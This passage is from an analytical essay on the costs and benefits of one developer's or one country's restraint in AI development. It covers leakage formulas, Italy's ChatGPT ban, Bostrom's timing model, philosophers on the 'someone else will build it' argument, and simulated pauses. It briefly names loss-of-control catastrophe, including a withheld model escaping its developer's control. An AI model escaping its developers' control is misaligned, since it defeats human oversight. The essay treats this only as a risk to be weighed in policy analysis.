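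It can also be unclear whether a law caused a delay. In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the biggest platforms give rivals equal access. European users would still get the assistant on Apple's computers and headsets, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), a European Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the Act prevented the launch and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption. Attributing the whole delay to the law would mean accepting Apple's account.

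This is weak evidence about relocation, because these companies already developed their main models elsewhere. A national cap on training would give developers a stronger reason to leave than a rule on what is sold in the country, since moving abroad would not exempt them from the sales rule.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded. Because ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries, economists could compare programmers who lost access with similar programmers who didn't.

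Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy between the four working days before Italy's ban and the four after it with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

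The ban had no detectable effect on overall output. About 23% of the users produced something on an average day, and the ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. Italian users did close fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and other tasks. Less experienced users, defined as those with newer accounts, became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code that they could not easily correct, or had been distracting them. Experienced users' output did not change systematically, though they closed fewer issues.

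An earlier paper on the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more alarming result. It found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. It measured output by software releases, which are rare, in a sample of just over 8,000 users. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced it with their 2024 paper, so the 50% figure is no longer a suitable estimate of a ban's economic cost.

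Italians also bypassed the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the following days, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many programmers needed neither, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard were still available.

The ban was cheap largely because people could easily avoid it. A restriction that is cheap for this reason will usually have a low f, so its low cost is weak evidence that it is worthwhile. Italy also restricted the use of just one product for a few weeks, and no developer lost its lead as a result. Programmers rely on AI far more now than in 2023, so a complete ban would probably be much more expensive today.

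### What a year's delay costs everyone

If everyone joins a restriction, P disappears and the threshold depends on D. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks D is very large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

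He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it at once then gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where p is the chance of annihilation. This is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Those limits apply to giving up superintelligence for ever. When the choice is how long to wait, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends considerably more caution. If the initial risk is 20%, it puts the best delay at about eight months if safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, and at 2.6 years if it reduces the risk by 50% a year. If the initial risk is 1%, it recommends launching immediately in both cases. It argues that the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its release,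 when researchers can study the system itself.

The same inputs give a break-even probability for a delay of one year. Launching now gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years. Waiting gives them roughly one more year of ordinary life and then, if they survive it, a launch at the lower risk of p × (1 − f). Bostrom's model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch, so:

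(1 − p) × 1,400 = 1 + 0.975 × (1 − p × (1 − f)) × 1,400

If the year removes half the risk, the two sides are equal when p is about 5%.

The figure of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.8% of the world's population. Spreading deaths evenly over 40 years gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the first few years, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The table shows how large the effect is.

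| Years of life left if AI goes well | Share of people who die during the year's wait | Threshold if the year removes half the risk | Threshold if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 20% |
| 60 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| 1,400 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.8% |

Even someone who expects AI to let people live for 1,400 years could support a one-year joint pause at a fairly low probability of catastrophe, provided the pause made AI meaningfully safer.

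Bostrom counts only people alive now, and says that a full assessment would have to consider more than that. Including future generations would lower the thresholds, since they would lose very little from a year's delay. Adding up years of life also leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. It would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would then be 42 years per person instead of 40.

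Delay also exposes humanity for longer to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which a superintelligence might help to prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risks of waiting against those of launching AGI and concludes that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Selfish people who care about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

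Anyone convinced by these arguments has a reason to object to joint restrictions as well as lone ones, because coordination removes only the position cost. Suppose D in the running example were 5 instead of 1. The joint threshold would rise from 2% to 10%, and the lone threshold from 40% to 120%, which no probability can reach. The lone threshold would still be twelve times the joint one, but a government that put p at 8% would now reject both restrictions.

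### Reaching the same target with fewer participants

Climate economists have a formula, from William Nordhaus, for how much partial participation adds to the cost of cutting emissions. He assumes that if the whole world cuts a fraction μ of its emissions, the cost is a × μ^θ, where a is a constant and θ is about 2.6. Costs rise faster than the cut because countries use the cheapest methods first, so doubling the cut makes it about six times as expensive.

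Suppose only countries with a share φ of the world's emissions take part. To achieve the same global cut, they have to cut μ/φ of their own emissions. The total cost is:

φ × a × (μ/φ)^θ = a × μ^θ × φ^(1−θ)

Partial participation therefore multiplies the total cost by φ^(1−θ). With half the emissions covered, this is 0.5^(−1.6), or about 3. With a quarter covered, it is about 9. The cost to each participant rises even more, because fewer countries share the total. At half participation, half as many countries share three times the cost, so each pays about six times as much.

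The formula works for the climate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country can make up for another by cutting more. An AI laboratory that has stopped all its dangerous work has nothing left to cut, and if a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe, the others can't compensate for it. The formula also leaves out the position cost, and θ reflects the cost of energy technologies, which doesn't indicate the cost of slowing AI.

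Nordhaus also holds the target fixed, while most AI proposals fix what each participant must do and let the total effect vary. Suppose a restriction costs the world 1 unit and removes half the risk (f = 0.5) if everyone joins, and ignore leakage and position. If half the developers join and each does only what it would have done with full participation, the cost is 0.5 and f is 0.25, so the threshold stays at 2%. To reach the original target, they would have to eliminate all the risk from their own work. Under Nordhaus's formula, the cost is then 3 and f is still 0.5, so the threshold is 6%. Combining the cost of 3 with an f of 0.25 gives 12%, which is wrong because it counts the cost of the extra effort but not the additional risk that effort removes.

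### Counting a loss twice

A rival's gain can correctly be counted in two places. The sales it takes from the laboratory that stopped belong in C, and the dangerous work it takes over lowers f through leakage. It is a mistake to also add to C the harm a reckless rival might do once it is ahead, because the leakage figure already covers that harm. In the example, adding another unit for it would raise the lone threshold from 40% to 60%.

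The same mistake is easy to make with influence over rules. If a laboratory values its influence because it brings in business, losing it is a cost. If the fear is that losing it will lead to weaker rules and make a catastrophe more likely, the loss belongs in f. A rival country's military dominance belongs in C, since the catastrophes in question are loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Anyone who widens the definition of catastrophe to include conquest has to take that dominance out of C.

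Pauses carry their own risk because existing systems can still cause harm while development is stopped. Although Gan calls this the exposure cost of waiting, it is a probability of catastrophe, so it should reduce f rather than be included in C.

Counting the whole world's losses also requires adjusting D. If one of the four laboratories stops and three fifths of its work moves to the others, the stop delays only a tenth as much progress as a joint stop would. If the world loses 1 unit from a joint stop, it therefore loses about 0.1 from the lone stop, and most of the laboratory's lost sales go to its rivals. With f at 0.05, the threshold is 0.1 / (0.05 × 100) = 2%, the same as for acting jointly. This result holds only if the danger is proportional to the amount of work and the rivals are no more reckless than the laboratory that stopped. But it suggests that much of the twentyfold gap comes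 from making one party bear the losses from stopping, and that a government could narrow the gap by compensating that party.

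## Estimating what one developer's restraint changes

In the running example, one laboratory out of four removes 5% of the risk by stopping. A common view in the AI industry is that the true figure is zero, since somebody else will build whatever a cautious developer does not. The argument runs as follows:

1. If we do not build this system, another developer will.
2. The danger comes from the system, whoever builds it.
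3. So holding back would not make anyone safer.
4. Holding back would cost us money and influence.
5. So we should build it.

The argument that one developer's restraint changes nothing because "another developer will build it" assumes that the other developer will build the same system just as soon and be just as careful. People who use this argument often give evidence only that somebody will build the system eventually.

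If a rival builds the same system as soon and as safely, f is zero. If the rival takes longer and somebody uses the extra time to make the system safer, f is positive. If a reckless developer takes the place of the most careful one, f can be negative.

A single expression for the leakage, L, covers all these cases. Let r be the chance that another developer builds the system. Let m be how dangerous its version would be compared with the original, so that m is 1.2 if it would be 20% more dangerous. Let g be the share of the danger that the delay removes. Then:

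L = r × m × (1 − g)

L now measures how much of the danger reappears elsewhere, and it can exceed 100%. The table uses L in the formula for one of the four laboratories, f = 0.5 × 0.25 × (1 − L).

| What happens if the laboratory stops | r | m | g | L | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival builds the same system, as soon and as safely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A rival builds it later | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
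| A less careful rival builds it as soon | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.025 |
| A less careful rival builds it later | 1 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.14 | −0.018 |
| A rival may not build it at all | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

If a delay removes 5% of the danger, a rival whose systems are just over 5% more dangerous cancels the benefit, so a developer's opinion of its rivals can determine whether it concludes that restraint reduces the danger. That opinion deserves some suspicion, because every developer has a motive to think the others reckless, and they can't all be more careful than the rest.

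### The weapons scientist

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that the same excuse could be given for almost anything. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber at Belsen, and few of us think this makes it acceptable to apply. Yet consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find the excuse hard to answer.

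Glover first distinguishes making no difference from making a difference too small to notice. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one of the hundred villagers' plates of beans. The next week they return with moral qualms, and each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Since nobody can notice the loss of one bean, each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers have still lost their lunch. Glover concludes that if a hundred people's similar acts together do noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

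A case in Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) shows where this stops applying. Many wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and each of many helpers can pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve them all. One pint gives each man only a drop, but he would not otherwise have had it, so each helper has a reason to pour. If the cart is already full, an extra pint only makes a pint overflow, so the helper has no reason to add it.

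A laboratory that slightly speeds up dangerous research adds a little to the risk many people face, like a bandit who takes one bean from each plate. It would be wrong to say that stopping "won't make a difference", because stopping would reduce that risk slightly. The claim would be right if rivals would completely replace the laboratory's work.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that a person's share of a group's result has no particular connection with what that person's own act changes. Giving each of n developers 1/n of the blame for a catastrophe therefore doesn't show how much one developer's restraint would reduce the risk. A laboratory with a quarter of the blame might have been able to prevent a quarter of the risk or none of it.

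Shares may be more useful for deciding who should pay afterwards. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case over the drug diethylstilbestrol in which nobody could establish which manufacturer had harmed which victim. The court divided liability by each company's share of the state market. Before the harm occurs, Shrader-Frechette recommends asking how much an act raises the risk, instead of whether it can be shown to cause harm. This approach suits AI because each laboratory could estimate beforehand how much it was adding to the danger, while it might be impossible to trace a catastrophe to one laboratory's research afterwards.

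Glover's main reply is that the scientist has left out most of the consequences. If he refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. He can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and his refusal may influence his colleagues. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these effects will not always justify refusing. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospect of work might do less harm by accepting.

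An AI laboratory that stops can likewise move its engineers and computers to safety research, and f should include whatever that research achieves. The research would also lower the danger from rivals' systems in the calculation above if the laboratory published its results and the rivals used them.

### Refusing to take part

Other philosophers think the scientist should refuse even if his refusal changes nothing. The best-known case is that of George, a chemist in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, an abridgement of Williams's criticism. George is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. He turns down a job in chemical warfare research because he opposes it, although he knows it will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. In the terms used here, m is above 1 and George's refusal has a negative f.

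A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams replies that this ignores most people's belief that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's. He connects this with integrity, since a person who gives up his deepest commitments whenever a calculation of consequences goes against them hardly has any.

Glover calls a similar idea the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but does not think it follows that they choose correctly, since their refusal to do wrong themselves may leave someone else worse off.

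A related objection is that each member of a group may be complicit, and so act wrongly, by belonging to a group that together does great harm, even if the group would have done the same harm without that member. Parfit defended this view in an earlier book but abandons it in *What We Together Do*. He now thinks the effects of single acts are enough to explain what is wrong, if we include earlier acts such as agreeing to take part. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot made things worse for the victim. But if the men had agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong when he agreed, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. Similarly, a laboratory that justifies racing by saying its rivals will race might bear some responsibility if saying so makes them more determined.

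Integrity can't be entered into the formula as a share of risk, because an objection based on integrity holds that building the system is wrong whatever the effect on risk. It may be a good reason for an engineer to resign or for a founder to close a company. It gives a government much less reason to restrict a developer, since the government wouldn't be building the system. If the restriction would put a more reckless developer in the lead, the government can't defend it by saying that the careful developer is no longer doing wrong.

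### When every developer makes the same argument

All four laboratories in the example can use the replacement argument at once. Each says truthfully that the other three will carry on, so all four do, and the system becomes inevitable only because everybody has accepted that it is.

Glover doubts that it helps to ask the usual question, "What if everyone did that?" He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that an act must be described fully before we imagine everyone doing it. Fully described, the scientist is working on chemical weapons when someone equally qualified would otherwise do so. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if he alone did. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to serious mistakes. Glover gives the example of a country in a balance of nuclear terror that disarms alone, on the grounds that the world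 would be better if every country disarmed, and is destroyed.

Parfit compares outcomes to heights on a landscape. Suppose two people would do best if both chose B, less well if both chose A, and worst if they chose differently. If both choose A, they are on a lower peak. Either would go downhill by moving alone, but together they could reach the higher peak. He concludes that each acts rightly, given what the other does, but that together they act wrongly.

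The replacement argument says that if one laboratory stops, someone else will build the system. If stopping alone would harm a laboratory and achieve nothing, this argument can give each laboratory in a race a sound reason to carry on alone. But it gives none of them a reason to reject a joint restriction, because if the restriction held, the other developers would stop too and the argument's claim would be false. A company that tells a regulator "if we don't, others will" is therefore giving a reason to regulate the others as well.

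The argument is also weaker for AI than in Glover's most disturbing cases. Almost anyone can replace a hired killer, but only a few organisations have the chips, money and staff to train the most advanced models. If one of them stopped, it could make a real difference, at least to when such models are built.

### How economists measure replacement: withheld oil

Climate policy has an older version of the same dispute. If California leaves oil in the ground, the price rises slightly. Other producers respond by pumping more, and consumers respond by using less. The share of each withheld barrel that others replace depends on which group responds more strongly:

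share replaced = supply response / (supply response + demand response)

Each group's response is the number of barrels by which it changes its consumption or production for a given rise in price. If consumers and other producers respond equally, other producers replace half of each barrel withheld and the other half stays unburned. They replace all of it only if consumers do not respond to price at all, or if other producers can supply unlimited amounts at the same price.

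Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that world oil use would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels for every barrel California did not produce, according to Inside Climate News' *To Meet Climate Goals, California Should Cut Oil Production, Report Says*. This means other producers would replace 40% to 80% of the lost oil. The Regulatory Review's *Yes, Curbing U.S. Fossil Fuel Extraction Does Reduce Climate Pollution* (2021) gives a replacement rate of about 50% for American oil in general.

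The range of these estimates makes a large difference to the break-even probability. If L were 0.4 for the lone laboratory, stopping would remove 7.5% of the risk, and the break-even probability would be 27%. If L were 0.8, stopping would remove 2.5%, and the break-even probability would be 80%. An estimate of AI leakage to the nearest 10% would not be credible, because AI lacks the public price and century of data available for oil.

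The quality of the replacement also matters for oil. SEI points out that producing California's oil releases more greenhouse gas than producing most other oil, so m is below 1 and withholding that oil has a larger benefit than one would estimate from the number of barrels alone.

How much others replace also depends on what they are already doing for their own reasons. SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* gives the results of Erickson and Lazarus's study of ending new fossil-fuel leases on American federal land. If the United States and other countries did little else about the climate, other sources could replace most of the lost production, and emissions in 2030 might fall by as little as 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a world already moving away from fossil fuels, the same policy could cut emissions by as much as 210 million tonnes.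 By analogy, one laboratory's restraint would remove more risk if its rivals were already short of chips or subject to limits of their own.

American environmental reviews often assumed that if the United States did not produce a given quantity of oil, somebody else would. SEI found that this assumption had no support in economics, and the courts have rejected it too. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal agency had approved coal leases in Wyoming, arguing that refusing them would not change emissions because power stations would get their coal elsewhere. The appeals court replied that less supply means a higher price, and that people burn less coal when it costs more.

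In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), another agency went further and argued that drilling off Alaska would lower emissions, since oil from countries with weaker environmental rules would otherwise take its place. The argument that a careful AI developer should stay in the race has the same form. The court found that the agency had left out how much less oil foreign consumers would use at the higher price expected without the drilling, though it did not find that the agency was wrong about foreign producers. A laboratory that appeals to its rivals' recklessness should likewise have to say how much later those rivals would finish if it held back.

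The comparison with oil has limits because any number of laboratories can use the same discovery, whereas other producers can't burn the barrel that California leaves in the ground. A developer that stops training models but still publishes its research may therefore slow nobody down. Computing power is more like oil. If a laboratory that pauses gives up its rented data centres, its rivals can hire them, but they can't use the chips if it keeps them for safety research.

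### Models that developers held back

The most direct evidence about AI would come from cases where a developer withheld a model and others later matched it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its largest version in November.

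So the restraint delayed public access to such a model by about six months. OpenAI had published a description of its method, which made copying easier, and the graduates copied the model partly to show that anyone could. The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a rival would have built it unaided. It also doesn't show how much risk the delay removed. OpenAI said when it released the full model that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and if the model was fairly harmless, delaying it can't have reduced the risk much.

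Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in 2026, is a more serious case because the danger was greater. But it is a poor measure of how long replacement takes, because rivals could study a public product once Anthropic had released Fable 5. Anthropic's complaint that GPT-5.5 shared a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards does not show when OpenAI matched Mythos, since two models can have the same weakness and very different abilities. Measuring the time properly would require giving both companies' models the same test and using the date on which the rival first had its model, which may be months before it announced the model.

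Withholding a model from the public reduces the chance of mass-casualty misuse because customers can't use it. But unlike not building the model, withholding it still lets the developer use it internally to speed up research, and the model could still escape the developer's control. For loss of control, f could therefore be close to zero even if nobody outside the company ever used the model.

Withholding a model can delay misuse only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one, which anyone can then download and run. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. If open-weight models were eight months behind, withholding would delay misuse by eight months at most.

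### How much time a short wait buys

Anthropic has taken two steps that could slow its own work. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security (TechCrunch's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). It also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

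Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects of one developer's restraint with the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period when AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. The earlier of his two milestones is when AI has fully automated AI research and does it as well as the best people, and the later is when AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

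A 14-day wait kept up throughout takeoff delays the earlier milestone by about two weeks and the later one by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the earlier one by about two months and the later one by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

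A single six-week postponement achieves much less than a two-week wait before every new model, because the effects of the repeated wait add up. The company's research also continues during the postponement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to study a later milestone, the arrival of superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Because both analyses rely on the same takeoff model, their rough agreement is no evidence that it is right.

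The share of danger that a delay removes depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer. The table uses the two rates from Bostrom's calculations, reductions in risk of 50% and 10% a year. For the waits, the delay is to the automation of white-collar work.

| Restraint | Delay | g if risk falls 50% a year | g if risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days | about 0.5% | under 0.1% |
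| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 4 weeks | 5% | 0.8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait throughout takeoff | 3.5–5 months | 18–25% | 3–4% |
| The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for | 1–2 years | 50–75% | 10–19% |

A measure with a small g can still be worthwhile if its cost is also small. If everyone accepted a delay of two and a half days, at the same daily cost as the one-year joint stop in the running example (1 unit in total), the delay would cost about 0.007 units. At the faster rate it would remove about 0.5% of a loss of 100, so it would be worth having at any catastrophe probability above roughly 1.5%. But such a delay is too short to count as a slowdown, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the year or two he wants.

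The table also assumes that the delay applies to the whole world. If one developer waits and its rivals do not, the world gains at most the length of the delay or the developer's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. If the leader waits four weeks and its nearest rival is ten days behind, the milestone is put off by ten days. If the developer in third place waits, the milestone isn't put off at all, unless the leaders were relying on that developer's work. The time gained is also worth less if only the developer that waited uses it to make AI safer, since the rival that overtakes it may not adopt what it learns.

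### Whether careful developers should be in the race at all

In a more ambitious form of the replacement argument, a careful developer does good by taking part. Amodei gives this as the reason for founding Anthropic, and calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". The company would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract staff and customers whom its rivals also wanted. He says the strategy does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

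Critics reply that a careful laboratory also speeds up the race. It trains powerful models, attracts investment and gives its competitors a reason to release theirs sooner. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

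The disagreement is over how much a careful laboratory's influence reduces the risk and how much its competition adds by leaving less time for safety research. Suppose its influence makes everyone's systems 10% less dangerous, but its competition brings them forward by three months. If safety research would have reduced the risk by 50% a year, the lost time raises the risk by 19%, and the overall risk is 7% higher than without the laboratory. If safety research reduces the risk by only 10% a year, the lost time raises it by less than 3%, and the laboratory lowers the overall risk by about 8%. The two effects cancel if the laboratory brings systems forward by about eight weeks at the faster rate of safety progress, or by a full year at the slower one. So people who expect extra time to reduce the risk a lot should be the most suspicious of a laboratory that shortens it. Amodei is one of them,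 since he says that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Nobody has measured either quantity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than careful practice at one company could provide. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Anthropic's supporters can point to its work with outside evaluators, a practice the White House accord later recommended to the whole industry. But the company's example may not have caused the accord, and recommending outside evaluation does not by itself make a model safe.

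A laboratory also needs evidence if it claims that others would immediately replace its dangerous research but could not replace its good practice. This might be true if its safety researchers were unusually good and its other engineers were not. Amodei notes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a laboratory might keep much of its good influence and speed up the others less by staying slightly behind them.

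Whether Anthropic should have entered the race is a separate question from whether it should leave now. If its arrival sped up the development of dangerous systems, its departure would not recover the lost time, because its rivals already have the investment and much of the knowledge. Leaving could still slow them by reducing competition, or it could give the lead to a less careful developer.

Replacement alone therefore does not easily explain Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If every developer's systems were bound to be dangerous and the others carried on, stopping might remove very little of the risk. The promise makes more sense if Anthropic's leaders would refuse to build such a system whatever anyone else did, or if they expect others to follow.

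## Estimating what one country's restraint changes

When a government stops every AI developer on its territory, their work can move only abroad. If the United States paused, most of that work could move only to China, whose labs are some months behind and have far fewer chips. The effect of an American pause therefore depends on how long it could last before China caught up, and on how dangerous China's systems would be.

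### How long a leader can stand still

Gan's model of two rival countries includes a formula for the catch-up time. The follower advances partly through its own research, at a speed a, and partly by copying the leader, for example by training on the output of the leader's models. Copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is G, the follower's speed is:

a + δ × G

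If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and leaves the follower less to copy, so the follower slows down. By the end it is advancing almost entirely through its own research. From a starting gap of G₀, it draws level after a time T:

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace with the leader, and gets four fifths of its progress from copying. Then u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. After six months it still has almost a third of the gap to close, which takes another six months. A six-month lead therefore lets the leader stop for 12 months before the follower catches up. A follower that did no copying would keep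 its old speed and catch up in six months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption in the model. The AI Futures Project proposed it as a judgement, together with a lead of four to eight months. Gan then calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from copying for the two figures to be consistent. That share, which nobody has measured, would have to be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

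A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibrated model this is easy, because at the same level of capability the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. At full speed the leader devotes half its computing power to making its systems more capable. It could cut that to just under 1% and still finish first, though finishing would take almost four years instead of 18 months.

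### Pausing alone and pausing together

Gan uses the model to simulate the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would cover this period in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability gain, which takes only the last three months. Safety research lowers the hazard at every later stage, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during a pause.

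The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country, on both of Gan's assumptions about when the danger ends.

| | First to finish ends the danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

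If the first country to finish ends the danger, the risk of catastrophe is 27% when both countries pause for 12 months and 29% when only the leader does. Pausing alone works almost as well because the leader spends the year on safety research before reaching its own most dangerous stage. The follower catches up only at the end of that year, when neither country's systems are yet very dangerous. The leader then restarts with a year's worth of extra chips and pulls ahead again.

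If f were 0.64 for the lone pause and 0.66 for the joint one, the thresholds in the running example would be 3.1% and 1.5%, a twofold difference instead of a twentyfold one.

The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. Two countries pausing together can continue for longer and reduce the risk further. A leading country can therefore reduce the risk nearly as much alone as with its rival while its lead lasts, but much less if a longer pause is needed.

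Stopping training does little good by itself. If the leader spends the year only serving customers, the probability falls from 80% to 71%, and the follower overtakes. A law that halted training without requiring laboratories to use the idle chips for safety work could waste most of the lead.

Lone restraint looks much worse in the second column, partly because that scenario is so dangerous. The lone pause cuts the total hazard by roughly two fifths, and the two-year joint pause cuts it by about two thirds. When catastrophe is almost certain, cutting the hazard by two fifths still leaves catastrophe very likely. If every hazard were scaled down until a race carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the lone pause would lower that chance to about 16% and the joint pause to about 9%. The lone pause would then have an f of about 0.36 instead of 0.05.

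Sharing safety research also helps a great deal when both countries remain dangerous. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the lone pause leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 94% for a race with the same sharing. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research, as long as the results do not help its rival build more capable systems.

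These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries. They also depend on how fast AI develops. If the same climb took 36 months at full speed, a race would have an 87% chance of ending in catastrophe. Even a well-timed lone pause would lower that only to 49%, because the leader could still stop for only about 12 months of a longer dangerous period. A two-year joint pause would lower it to 26%.

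### Domestic rules that raise global risk

If the first country to finish ends the danger, a monthly cap on risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader only in the late stages. The follower then catches up, with systems that are almost as capable but backed by less safety research. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13% in a race to 47% under the cap.

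Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the rule that makes companies do their research with an older model, which raises the global probability to 87%. Gan's figure suggests that Congress should ask how far behind China would be when such a rule had its greatest effect. It doesn't show that the waiting period would backfire, because it covers only one lag in one scenario.

Rules that spread the delay more evenly do better in the model. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research throughout and 25% to safety, the global probability falls to 41%. Another rule raises safety research to 25% by taking computing power from customers rather than from capability research. It doesn't slow the leader, so it uses up none of the lead, and it still lowers the probability to 57%.

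Even a well-designed slowdown can go too far. If the leading country cuts capability research to the lowest share that keeps its lead, while 25% still goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 67%, nearly all of it from the follower. The chance is still 67% if both countries remain dangerous until they finish, but under the 5% rule it is then 86%. To rank these rules, a government has to decide whether finishing first would let it stop a foreign catastrophe.

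### How large the American lead is

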